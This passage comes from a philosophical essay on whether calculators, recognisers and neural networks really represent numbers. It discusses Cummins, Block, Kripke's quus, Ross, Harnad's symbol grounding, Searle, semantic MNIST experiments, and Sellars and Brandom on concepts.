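| Read as d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Read as 3d | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Read as 7d | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Read as 9d | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These four are the only readings that fit. Once a reading assigns a number to "1", addition determines the rest, since "2" has to be "1 + 1" and so on. The remaining multipliers fail because they give more than one figure the same number. Multiplying by two, for instance, would make both "0" and "5" stand for zero.

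The column for "5" is the same in every row because "5" is the only figure apart from "0" that gives "0" when added to itself. Five is the only number apart from zero that does this modulo 10. So the adder's behavior determines which of the ten numbers "5" stands for, whereas "3" could stand for three, nine, one or seven.

Adding a second key that multiplies two digits and keeps the last digit of the product rules out every reading but the ordinary one. With this key, the machine shows that 1 × 1 = 1. Under the 3d reading, this would mean 3 × 3 = 3, but the last digit of 3 × 3 is 9. The 7d reading would give 7 × 7 = 7 where the last digit should be 9, and the 9d reading would give 9 × 9 = 9 where it should be 1.

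This assumes that the second key means multiplication. Someone who insisted on the 3d reading could say that the key multiplies the two numbers and then multiplies the result by seven. When the machine shows 2 × 4 = 8, the digits on this reading stand for six, two and four, and 6 × 2 × 7 is 84, which ends in four. Nothing the machine does rules this out, and the only objection is that no one wants a key for that function.

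### Readings that cheat

Cummins accepts that several interpretations may fit the same machine. He compares representation to mathematical modelling, where a set of equations can model one system well and another less well, and nobody asks which system the equations "really" represent. An adding machine no doubt simulates functions besides addition, but he thinks this does not undermine the explanation of how it adds.

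Cummins can't allow every reading of the display, or every adding machine would also be a multiplying machine. Suppose someone insists that an ordinary adder multiplies. For 2 + 2 it shows "4", which they read as four, the product of two and two. For 1 + 3 it again shows "4", but now they must read it as three, the product of one and three. They can keep this up only by ignoring the display and doing the multiplication themselves, which Cummins calls cheating.

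In a less blatant case, someone could say that the adder computes 2π times the sum, and multiply whatever it shows by 2π. The structure matches perfectly, but the interpreter is doing the multiplication. Cummins therefore wants the interpretation to be *direct*, meaning roughly that the machine does the computing and the interpretation is trivial. He admits that he doesn't know how to define this. Anyone used to decimal numbers would have to calculate to use a base-3 adding machine, yet it is a perfectly good adding machine.

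The slide rule is another awkward case. It adds two lengths, but its user reads off a product because its maker spaced the numbers so that adding lengths multiplies them. Most people would say that a slide rule multiplies, although the multiplication depends largely on how people interpret the lengths.

In Cummins's strangest example, a display of "5" stands for Richard Nixon and every other figure has its usual meaning. The adding machine then simulates a function that is just like addition, except that it has Nixon wherever addition has five. Cummins replies that such a function is "cooked up", but he again has no general account of what makes it so. He leaves it to someone else to supply one or to show that the problem is serious enough to defeat his view.

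A machine's behavior rules out most readings of its figures only if something else has already settled which functions are worth considering. For a pocket calculator, human interests could settle that. This is less of a problem for Cummins than some of his critics might expect, because he isn't trying to explain what makes a thought be about something. He calls the relation in his theory "s-representation", with "s" for "simulation", to distinguish it from intentionality.

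### A gate with two names

Examining the gates that do the adding may not settle what a figure means. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a gate whose inputs and output are always at 4 volts or 7 volts, and whose output is at 4 volts only when both inputs are. It is an AND gate if 4 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 7 volts does.

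| Inputs | Output | If 4 V is 1 | If 4 V is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 V, 4 V | 4 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 4 V, 7 V | 7 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V, 4 V | 7 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 7 V, 7 V | 7 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate. Both columns describe the same voltages, so no measurement could show which gate the circuit is.

The choice also affects what a whole adder computes. Suppose a four-bit adder that wraps at sixteen receives 0101 and 1010 and gives 1111, so 5 + 10 = 15. If we swap which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1, the same inputs and output read as 1010 and 0101 giving 0000, so 10 + 5 = 0. Under that reading, the machine always adds its two numbers plus one, still wrapping at sixteen.

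Searle concludes from this kind of freedom that we say very little about something when we call it a computer. He suggests that his wall must contain some pattern of changes that one could interpret as running the word processor WordStar. Block replies that matching one actual run isn't enough. To compute 0 + 1 = 1, the wall would need a state for "0" and a state for "1" followed by another state for "1", and a different input would have to have led to the right different output. A rock doesn't meet that condition, however we label its states. So people have a good deal of freedom in interpreting a device, but the device limits that freedom.

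### Plus and quus

All four readings of the one-digit adder agree with everything the machine can do. It can do only a hundred different sums, and a person could check them all. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke raised a problem about sums that no one has done yet. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains how the problem applies to machines, drawing on Jeff Buechner's account of Kripke's unpublished lectures.

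Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case she should have answered 5. Her earlier sums don't refute the sceptic, because plus and quus agree on all of them. She may remember telling herself that she meant plus, but he will ask what she meant by "plus". If she has added larger numbers, he can replace 57 with a number larger than any she has used.

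Suppose a calculator shows "5" for 68 + 57. Calling it a faulty adding machine seems natural, but it assumes that the machine is supposed to add, which is what we are trying to establish. Saying that it would have shown 125 if it were working properly assumes the same thing. The programmer could tell us what she intended, but then the answer comes from her rather than from what the machine does.

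According to James Ross (1992) in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Kripke concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether the machine adds. Ross thinks he should have concluded that it doesn't. He argues that anything that really adds must exclude every function incompatible with addition, and no physical feature of a machine excludes them all. Such a function can match addition until a point the machine wouldn't reach before the universe ended. Ross says the machine only simulates addition, "the way puppets walk".

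Ross believes that people really do add. Someone who adds eleven and eleven is doing something that would have given forty-four if both numbers had been twenty-two, provided he made no mistake. Ross thinks reasoning must be definite in the same way, because a valid argument is one whose form never leads from truth to falsehood. If it were unsettled which form a person's reasoning had, its validity would be unsettled too.

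Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, states the argument that all formal thinking is determinate and no physical process is determinate, so no formal thinking is a physical process. This implies that a brain, if it is only a physical thing, can't add any more than a calculator can.

Feser (2013) borrows an older example about trees in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, a longer defence of Ross. Most people can easily picture five trees in a row but can't picture exactly fifty. Yet the idea of 5,000,000 trees is as clear as the idea of five, and distinct from the idea of 4,999,999. The example is good evidence that understanding a number isn't the same as picturing it. But it doesn't distinguish people from calculators, which store different codes for 5,000,000 and 4,999,999 and no pictures of either.

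### The missing integer

In Plough's *Computers Can't Do Math* (2024), Schaengold retells the argument as a story about first-graders. A boy named Saul gets good marks for adding single digits and can count the players for a baseball team. When he and a friend want to buy two gumballs at 40 cents each, Saul says they need 67 cents because 40 + 40 is 67. He says 50 + 50 is 67 too. The friend realises that Saul was never adding, even when he got the right answers, and Schaengold thinks the same is true of all machines.

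He supports this with a number that some machines can't store. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps only twenty-four binary digits of a number, along with a scale factor. That is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, the format can store only every other whole number, and the first one it misses is 16,777,217. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gives 16,777,216 again, so a counter that goes up in ones would stick there.

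No such machine could discover by counting that it had skipped a number. Schaengold argues that if people did arithmetic this way, there might be a whole number between 5 and 6 that they had always skipped without noticing. He finds that absurd and concludes that people must do something else that takes the infinite into account despite their finite memories.

The 32-bit floating-point format can't store 16,777,217, but the ordinary 32-bit format for whole numbers stores it exactly, and software can use more memory when a number needs it. Schaengold also gives 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998 as an example of a hazardous subtraction and invites readers to ask Google for the answer. But the common 64-bit floating-point format holds both numbers exactly and gives the correct answer, 1, so if a program gets this wrong, finite memory isn't the cause.

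Schaengold is right that every actual computer has some largest number it can store, but a computer can deal with numbers without storing them one at a time. A proof-checking program can confirm that no whole number lies between any whole number and the next, using a few lines of symbols that cover every case. That is much closer to how a person knows that no whole number lies between 5 and 6. Schaengold could still say that the program only simulates proof, but he could no longer use the gap in the number format to support that claim.

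### People run out of numbers too

The quickest reply to the simulation argument is that human beings are finite too. Philip Goff makes this point in Conscience and Consciousness' *Can Calculators Add?* He imagines a poor calculator that can't handle numbers above 100, and says there is no fact about whether it adds or computes a version of quus that departs from addition at that point. A better calculator only has a higher limit. Brains also have a limit, so by the same reasoning there is no fact about whether a brain adds. But Goff is certain that he is adding when he does mathematics, and he draws the unusual conclusion that his thinking can't be reducible to the workings of his brain.

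Robert Oerter used the same similarity against Ross. Feser (2013) reports in *Can machines beg the question* that Oerter imagines a woman called Hilda who can add, and objects that Ross's argument should apply to her as much as to a machine. Ross had already tried to answer this objection in his paper. He says he can't follow an argument whose sentences are too long to remember, but he compares this to being unable to argue in Portuguese. He thinks such limits affect which cases a person can work through, not the form of what the person is doing.

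An engineer could likewise say that running out of digits needn't affect the form of what a calculator does with the digits it has. Ross needs a reason to treat the limit as accidental in Hilda but decisive in the machine, and his reason is that her thought already has a definite form. Wein (2013), in *Purity of Form and Function*, complains that Ross hardly explains these "pure forms", and sees no good reason to believe that human thinking needs them.

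A reader of Goff's post makes a similar argument. He holds that a person and a calculator both do something that matches addition for small numbers and is undefined for very large ones, but that the person also has a general idea of addition and believes she is following it. The calculator has no such belief, but a more elaborate machine might. Another reader objects that one must understand what addition is even to deny that people add.

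That objection has some force, since the sceptic has to grasp the difference between plus and quus in order to explain it. But the objection doesn't show what his grasp consists in. The reply from finitude is also incomplete, because it puts people and machines in the same position but doesn't settle whether both add, neither does, or the question has no answer for either.

### Opening the case

Several readers of Feser's post, at least one of them a former programmer, answered Kripke by saying that one can examine a machine's circuit as well as its outputs. An adder treats every column of digits the same way and passes a carry to the next column. A machine for quus would need an extra part to test whether either number had reached 57, and an engineer could check for that part without doing any sums.

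One of these readers adds that logic gates, unlike outputs, aren't ambiguous. Block's gate shows that they are, but this ambiguity doesn't support the quus interpretation, because relabeling the voltages can't add a test for 57 to a circuit that lacks one. The reply seems right for numbers the machine can handle, since a working adder and a working quus machine would differ physically.

It is harder to say whether a machine adds when the numbers are large. One reader describes a calculator that shows "Error" for anything above 10⁹⁹. It might be adding and failing beyond that point, or perfectly carrying out a function that has "Error" as one of its values. Another reader points out that a typical computer, taken literally, doesn't add, because if one keeps adding 1, the register eventually overflows and starts again, like the one-digit adder but with many more digits. In this case, inspection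 definitely shows that the machine adds modulo some enormous number rather than performing ordinary addition.

To get from there to plain addition, one has to idealise the machine by supposing that it has more columns, each built like those it already has. It would then go on giving correct sums. Scientists idealise people in the same way. Block mentions the conventional wisdom in cognitive science that people with unlimited memory and the right motivation could keep a conversation going for ever, although real people get tired and die.

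Kripke's challenge then becomes a question about which idealisation to use. One can extend the calculator with more columns of the same kind, or with more columns and a test that makes it treat very large numbers differently. The existing machine would be part of either. The first extension is simpler, and any engineer would choose it. But it is hard to say whether its simplicity makes it true that the machine was adding all along, or only makes "adding" the most convenient description.

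### Content for the sake of an explanation

Egan would accept the convenient description. She argues that scientists who model the mind as a computer attribute two kinds of content to its states. *Mathematical content* comes with the function the mechanism computes, because anyone who says that something adds is already treating its inputs and outputs as numbers. *Cognitive content* concerns things in the world, such as edges or the position of a hand, and connects the mathematics to the ability the scientist is trying to explain.

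One of her examples is a sailor who knows the distance and bearing from his home port of both his ship and a buried treasure. He subtracts one vector from the other to find his course. According to one theory of how people reach for things, the brain does the same subtraction with the positions of the hand and the target. The two cases have the same mathematical content but entirely different cognitive content.

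Egan also imagines a mechanism, Visua, that responds to the edges of objects and so helps its owner see. An identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows and is just as useful there. Someone writing a textbook for Earth would say the mechanism represents edges. Someone writing for both planets could say it represents "edgedows", a made-up category that includes edges and shadows, but readers would find the term a nuisance. These descriptions are all acceptable, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to explain and to whom.

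This suggests that the adding machine's rival readings needn't worry us much. The calculator counts as adding because that description explains how a shopkeeper gets his totals right. The 3d reading fits the one-digit adder but doesn't explain anything that anyone has asked about. As for quus, Egan notes that describing a finite device by a function with infinitely many cases, such as addition, involves some idealisation. She doesn't think that every reading is acceptable, because the device must use its states in a way that helps with the task.

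Egan's view makes sense of what engineers and scientists do, but it relies on people who already have purposes and questions, so it doesn't explain how their own thoughts get their meaning. She doesn't claim that it does. She says that computational theories are supposed to help explain how there can be original intentionality, and would fail if they assumed it in the states they describe.

Mathematical content also stays the same wherever the mechanism is. Egan says a circuit that smooths out a signal for the eye would compute the same function if it served the ear. Cummins accepts a similar consequence for robots. A robot whose inner states simulate a purely numerical function will pick up trash just as well as one whose states stand for the trash, so long as the two functions have the same structure. By this standard, nothing in a calculator that totals a farmer's eggs is about eggs, and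 the calculator would do the same with a "5" even if there had never been five of anything.

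## Whether contact with the things counted supplies meaning

A calculator that totals a farmer's eggs has no contact with the eggs, because the farmer counts them and presses the keys. Perhaps the "5" on the panel would have a meaning of its own if the eggs themselves caused it to appear. A machine that works this way is easy to build. A belt carries the eggs past a beam of light, and each time an egg interrupts the beam, a sensor adds one to a stored code. After five eggs the panel shows "5", without anyone counting them or pressing a key.

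Many philosophers think meaning begins with links of this sort. On the simplest version, which Fodor calls the crude causal theory, a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Cummins examines this theory and more careful versions of it in *Covariance II*.

Dretske proposed a stricter version in 1981. A state M carries the information that p only if P(p | M) = 1, which means that p is certain whenever M occurs. By this definition a state carries many pieces of information. If the label "5" guarantees that the panel is showing a "5", it also guarantees that bar a is lit and that the panel has power. Dretske takes the meaning to be the most specific of these, the one that includes the others.

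### Shapes, not quantities

The recogniser's label "5" correlates with the figure "5". If its camera points at the sign outside a car park, the label also correlates with five free spaces, but only because somebody has made the figure on the sign depend on the number of spaces. On the front of a bus, the same figure identifies a route, so the recogniser produces the same label without tracking any quantity. If the camera were pointed at five eggs, the recogniser would produce whichever label their outlines happened to fit.

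So if a state means what it reliably responds to, the recogniser's state can represent the figure "5" without representing the number five. It may not represent even the figure, since a letter "S" on the panel produces the same label, and so does an unplugged panel if the recogniser tests only whether segments b and e are dark. People would naturally call these mistakes, but it is hard to explain why under the crude causal theory.

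### An 8 with a bar hidden

Suppose a strip of tape covers bar b on a panel showing an "8". The six visible bars form a "6", so a recogniser with a camera outputs "6", which seems to be a mistake. But if the recogniser's internal state means whatever reliably causes it, and taped 8s cause it as reliably as 6s do, then the state means "6, or 8 with b hidden" and the output was correct. Fodor's disjunction problem is that the same argument makes any other mistake count as correct too.

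Nearly all 8s produce "8", but 8s with tape over bar b produce "6" every time. Any error counts as reliable if its circumstances are described in enough detail, and this is a problem for the objection that 8s don't *reliably* produce "6".

A more promising reply is that the state means whatever would cause it in good conditions, when nothing covers the bars. This is reasonable for a machine with a designer. But the theory is supposed to explain meaning without relying on a designer, so it needs another reason to count an uncovered panel as the good condition. Defining the good condition as the one in which the recogniser makes no mistakes would be circular.

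Fodor came to prefer a different answer, that the state means 6. A taped 8 produces the label "6" only because real 6s do. If 6s stopped producing the label, taped 8s would stop too, but if someone peeled off the tape, 6s would still produce it. Fodor calls this asymmetrical dependence.

Cummins objects that the result depends on where one breaks the connection. His example is a person who mistakes shrews for mice, but the recogniser shows the problem more plainly. The figure produces a pattern at the camera, and a table inside the recogniser turns the pattern into a label. Deleting the table's entry for "6" stops both 6s and taped 8s from being labelled "6", as Fodor's account requires. But if the maker changes to a style of "6" that has no top bar, 6s no longer produce the old pattern, while taped 8s still do and are still labelled "6". Fodor gets the asymmetry he needs only by breaking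 one connection at the table and the other at the panel. Cummins admits that he can't refute someone who adopts that rule, but he doubts that anything so contrived could explain why the state means what it does.

Cummins also tells a story about a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. She would have no connection with mice if she had not practised on shrews, yet she thinks of what she has learned to catch as a mouse. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this reply ad hoc.

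Some 6s fail to produce the label because they are unlit or behind a pillar. To include them, a defender of the theory has to claim that every 6 would produce "6" if it had a fair chance. For the recogniser, a fair chance means power, light and a clear view, but a person who recognises a cat must also pay attention and draw the right conclusions from what she already knows. Those are mental states whose meaning the theory was meant to explain.

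Fodor answers that a reliable correlation is enough, whatever mechanism produces it. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid people once believed made things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That definition identifies something but doesn't explain what it is.

### What the state is for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, report that philosophers of cognitive science now largely agree that what a state represents also depends on its history. Selection or learning can give a state a job, which it can then fail to do. For example, cells in the visual part of the brain have the job of detecting edges because doing so helped earlier animals survive. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

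Dretske first tried to explain error by appealing to a learning period. While an animal or machine is learning, a particular state occurs only when some condition p is true, and the rest of the system comes to depend on that state. Later the state can occur when p is false, and that is an error. A recogniser trained on clean panels and then shown an 8 with tape on it seems to fit this account.

But a taped 8 would also have produced "6" if it had appeared during training, unless further training had corrected the error, so the perfect record was partly luck. Real learners seldom have a perfect record. The programs that learned from faulty seven-bar displays did not, so by this standard they never had a learning period.

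By 1986 Dretske was explaining error through functions. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle goes to "full" and misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. By the same reasoning, a recogniser whose function is to indicate digits misrepresents a taped 8.

The gauge gets its function from its makers, so Dretske also wanted a natural example. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down toward the north, so the bacteria there swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, so a southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies.

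Whether the magnet misinformed the bacterium depends on which function we assign it. It did if its function is to indicate the direction of safe water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Likewise, the taped 8 led the recogniser to make an error if its function is to indicate which digit the panel is showing, but not if its function is to indicate which bars are visible.

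Dretske thinks the bacterium is too simple for the question to have a definite answer. He imagines adding a temperature sensor, since surface water is usually warmer, and an internal device that changes the direction of swimming when either the magnet or the sensor changes. The device's state would correlate with safe water, rather than with magnetism or temperature alone. If the organism could also learn new cues, there wouldn't even be a fixed list of nearby causes that the state could mean instead.

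A digit recogniser in a lift could have something similar if it also picked up the spoken announcements and learned from the order of the floors, as Wellons did when the hidden bar misled him. Its state for "6" would then correlate better with the sixth floor than with any pattern of bars, although Cummins points out that extra cues can't distinguish mice from shrews when both trigger every cue.

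Millikan looks at what happens after the state occurs. For her, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. A honeybee's dance points in a direction, and the bees that watch it fly that way. This behaviour has survived because earlier bees found flowers by following such dances, so the dance means that there are flowers in that direction.

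The bees also needed to avoid predators and pesticide, but Millikan doesn't include this in the dance's meaning. Cummins explains the distinction with a pendulum. Physicists can work out how a pendulum would swing without air resistance and add the resistance afterwards, but they can't work out how it would swing without a length. In the same way, the flowers are basic to the dance's success, while the lack of pesticide is a background condition. By this reasoning, the bacterium's magnet indicates safe water, because its ancestors survived by reaching safe water and not by heading north.

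On Millikan's approach, the recogniser's labels could represent more than shapes. Suppose a packing machine uses a recogniser to read order slips and puts five eggs in the box when the label is "5". Customers keep buying the machine because the boxes contain as many eggs as they ordered. The number of eggs then helps explain why the label succeeds, and one could argue that the label, in this machine, means that someone wants five. On a theory that considers only what causes the label, it would represent only the figure on the slip. But the customers select the machine for their own purposes, as the franchise holder did with the coin tester, so a believer in original intentionality will say that the meaning is still borrowed.

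### Copies without a past

If meaning depends on history, an exact copy may lack the meaning of the original. Cummins imagines a duplicating machine like the transporter in *Star Trek*. His duplicate would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory none of its inner states would represent anything, even though it would behave exactly as he does. Anyone who thinks of the mind as a kind of program will find this hard to accept, because on that view two systems running the same program on the same data should have the same representations.

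Software is routinely copied. A company can train one recogniser and install copies of it in a thousand lifts, though only the original was trained. A follower of Millikan could say that the copies inherit the original's functions, since they are built as they are because the original was built that way. Cummins credits this idea to Clayton Lewis and thinks it has considerable merit. Genes, after all, are copied without regard to what made them useful. The idea wouldn't apply to a recogniser that came together by accident.

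Cummins accepts that history can matter to what someone believes. If he says "I sold my car for a thousand dollars", he may be right, but his duplicate would be wrong to say the same because the duplicate never owned the car. He thinks that Millikan was explaining beliefs of this kind, and that the representations inside a computer are a different kind of thing.

He also doubts that we need to know a state's history to know what it means. If bees always responded to a dance by flying to a pile of rocks, milling about and going home, he thinks we could fairly say that the dance meant rocks in that direction, even if we couldn't explain how it evolved.

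### The dictionary

An egg counter or a bee dance uses signs one at a time, but words and numerals also combine with one another. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how a whole system of such symbols could have meaning of its own. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. This would be difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though codebreakers have managed comparable feats by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way, because every entry leads to more unknown characters. Adding all of Chinese literature to the dictionary wouldn't help.

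Harnad's target was programs that work by explicit rules for symbols, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the same problem for language models.

Harnad proposes to ground some of the symbols in the senses through two kinds of representation. An *iconic* representation is a copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. It lets a person judge whether two horses look alike. Identifying an animal as a horse also requires a *categorical* representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things they might be confused with. People learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them too. The word "horse" is then a name for whatever has those features.

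The two dark bars are a very small categorical representation. They distinguish "5" from the nine other digits, but they would not be enough if the panel could also show a minus sign, because a minus sign leaves both bars dark too.

Harnad would still not say that the recogniser's label means "this is a 5". He calls names that a machine can attach to things but not combine "just an inert taxonomy". They begin to have meaning when the system can put them together. For example, "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Someone who can identify horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see.

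A phone app that photographs a printed sum and displays the answer joins the recogniser's grounded labels, which don't combine, to the calculator's ungrounded codes, which do. It only appears to provide what Harnad asked for, because it grounds "5" in the look of a printed figure, which is like grounding "horse" in the look of the printed word.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that connecting a word to a sensory image connects one representation to another, which does not explain how the image comes to be about a horse. Harnad partly agrees, saying that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. In his view, symbols get their meanings from the whole system's ability to discriminate, identify and describe the things they stand for. If a machine could do all of this as well as a person can, he would count it as grounded in the world, though he accepts that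 its symbols might still mean nothing to it subjectively.

### The man in the robot

Searle had already discussed a similar suggestion from people at Yale. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. They thought such a robot would really understand, unlike a program that only exchanges sentences about hamburgers.

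Searle answers that supporters of the proposal already concede that handling symbols isn't enough, because they add causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines taking the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this. He matches shapes as before and learns no Chinese. The operator with the lamps and switches could run the egg counter in the same way without knowing there were any eggs.

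Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link. Harnad's proposal suggests why that link might be wrong. He criticises the idea that one can build a complete symbol system first and add the senses afterwards, and Searle's robot is built that way. In Harnad's own design, learning to pick out horses is a large part of the work. A man who received only the resulting names would be doing only the rest, so his ignorance would be weaker evidence about whether the whole system understands.

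Searle could still say that a camera and a network only add more causes, and that no number of causes amounts to understanding. But he would need a separate argument for that claim, because the ignorance of the man in the Chinese room was supposed to show it.

### Counting key presses

Unlike a horse, the number five reflects no light and causes nothing, so no causal chain leads from it to an eye or a camera. Any contact people have with numbers must come through things they can count.

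Hauser and Rapaport disagree in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005) about how much contact a calculator has with the things it counts. Hauser, who calls his calculator Cal, starts from Dretske's demand that at least some of a machine's symbols be signs of what they stand for. He suggests that for "2" this could only mean being able to produce the numeral reliably when there are two of something. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum she was doing in her head. Hauser argues that if this is enough for her, it's enough for Cal, so long as Cal can count key presses and the repetitions of a step in its own program.

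Rapaport replies that Cal can't count them, because it is only a pocket calculator. He says Cal instead links the numerals on its keys and panel to structures inside it, which he is willing to call numbers. He admits that these structures are arguably numerals too, but doesn't think this matters. It matters a good deal to anyone worried about Harnad's dictionary, because the code 0101 is a way of writing five, so the link from "5" to 0101 is one more dictionary entry.

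Rapaport is right about ordinary use, since 2 + 3 = takes four key presses and the panel shows "5". But on many calculators, if one enters 0 + 1, each press of the equals key adds 1. The panel then shows how many times someone has pressed that key, and the machine can add seven to the result. So Cal can have something like the contact Hauser describes, but only when a person decides to use it as a counter. Rapaport's other objections are harder to answer. Cal can't set itself a problem or interpret its own result, and it has no way to connect counting with the sums that people give it.

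The egg counter doesn't need anyone to press a key, and its "5" depends directly on how many eggs pass its light beam. Touching eggs are the counterpart of the hidden bar. Two of them may interrupt the beam only once, so one can ask whether the "5" means five eggs or five interruptions. But if contact with quantities were all that the display lacked, the beam would supply it and the egg counter would understand five, which few people would say it does.

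Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, is at the other extreme. Hauser thinks that if words needed sights and sounds to have meaning, most of the words in Keller's books would have meant little or nothing to her, which he finds absurd. He adds that a person blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and roughly what colours are. Rapaport points out that Keller still had her sense of touch.

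Both are right, and numbers are an unusually good case for Keller. Someone who can't see has no direct contact with red, but five taps on the hand are as good an example of five as five lights, because numbers aren't tied to any one sense. Her life is evidence that narrow contact can be enough, but she did have some contact, so it can't show that a mind could do without any.

### Dots instead of numerals

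MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits for training and testing recognisers. *On the notion of number in humans and machines* (Bátfai, Papp and colleagues, 2019), from a group at the University of Debrecen, describes a task called semantic MNIST, in which pictures of up to nine dots replace the digits. The network has to answer "8" when it gets eight dots. This task is close to what Hauser thought contact with a number would have to be.

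In the basic version, programs designed for ordinary image recognition were trained on 60,000 pictures and then labelled 10,000 others. Seven programs, each with several layers of processing, labelled between 94% and 100% correctly. A simpler program, which gives every pixel a weight for each label and adds up the weights, scored about 61%, although it had scored 92% on handwritten digits.

To keep networks from succeeding by remembering where dots tend to fall, Bátfai and colleagues set aside 59 of the 484 possible positions for the test pictures and used only the others for training. With dots of a single pixel, the seven layered programs still scored between 88% and almost 100%, so they had learned something that carried over to new positions. The simple program fell to 11.07%. In the matching set with larger dots, the same share of test pictures (1,107 of 10,000) contain no dots, so the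 program probably answered "0" every time. It had learned nothing about the pixels where the test dots were, so it could not tell a picture with nine dots in those places from a blank one.

A program could pass this test by measuring total brightness instead of counting dots. When every dot is one pixel, the number of dots is also the number of lit pixels, so a light meter with a suitable scale would pass too. The group also made pictures of small symbols, including crosses and square outlines, which can differ in how many pixels they light. The results were much worse, and the best program scored 47% with up to nine symbols. But the test pictures were also smaller, the symbols could overlap so that it was unclear how many there were, and about nine in ten of the training pictures in a comparable set of dots contained exactly nine. It's hard to say which of these differences caused the errors.

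The group's main conclusion is that networks learn small numbers best, roughly those below four. People also find these numbers easy, and can usually tell how many things there are without counting when there are only a few. In a phone game the group made, players had a short time to touch the numeral that matched a number of dots, and the 104 results they sent in were consistent with this limit.

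The evidence for the networks is weaker than it looks. When there were at most three symbols, two programs scored 94% and 95%, which the group counts as good performance. But 9,053 of the 10,000 test pictures contained exactly three, so a program that always answered "3" would have scored almost 91%. With up to four dots, the simple program scored 63.17%, and exactly 6,317 of the test pictures had four, so it seems to have answered "4" every time.

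The experiment does change what produces the label. The digit recogniser outputs "5" in response to a shape, whereas a successful dot network outputs "5" in response to five dots, or at least to something that five dots have in common. If meaning comes from contact with the things counted, the dot network's "5" has a better claim to represent a quantity. Training on dots alone can't settle whether that quantity is the number of things or the amount of light. Varying the dots' sizes would help, and so would a network that gave the same answer for five taps, much as Dretske's bacterium needed a second sensor.

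Even so, the network has learned ten separate answers. Nothing in its training indicates that five comes between four and six, and it would have learned just as easily if the labels "5" and "8" had been swapped throughout. It would give a picture with eleven dots one of the same ten labels. Bátfai and colleagues themselves say that programs use people's notion of number because they don't yet have their own.

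## What having a concept adds to sorting correctly

A person, unlike the dot network, connects "five" to the other number words. Five comes after four, is less than eight and can't also be seven. Many philosophers think a response needs connections of this kind to count as applying a concept.

In a 1991 example that Nelson (2020) quotes in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, Colin Allen and Marc Hauser imagined someone who is taught to pick out distributors from other car engine parts by their shape. He might become very good at it without knowing what a distributor does, and people would then hesitate to say that he had the concept of one. Pigeons had already learned to tell photographs with trees from photographs without, and Allen and Hauser doubted that this gave them the concept of a tree.

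### Iron, thermostats and a parrot

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars explained what such a sorter lacks. As Brandom puts it in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, a person needs two abilities to observe that something is red.

Having the concept red includes the ability to respond to red things reliably and differently from other things. A lump of iron does something similar when it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and to that extent it classifies them. A thermostat and a land mine also respond to some conditions and not to others. A parrot could learn to say "That's red" in exactly the same circumstances as a person would.

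For Brandom, having a concept also requires the ability to use the response in reasoning. A person who says "that's red" treats it as following from "that's scarlet", as implying "that's coloured" and as ruling out "that's green". A parrot trained to say "that's red" when it sees something red makes none of these connections. Brandom concludes that the words mean nothing to the parrot, although they may mean something to people, who can draw conclusions from them as they would from a gauge reading.

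By this standard, the recogniser is like a parrot that has learned ten phrases. Sellars thinks a language couldn't consist only of reports on what is in front of the speaker, because an utterance is a report only if something follows from it. So a recogniser with ten thousand labels, for letters, traffic signs and breeds of dog, would be no closer to having a concept if it couldn't infer one label from another.

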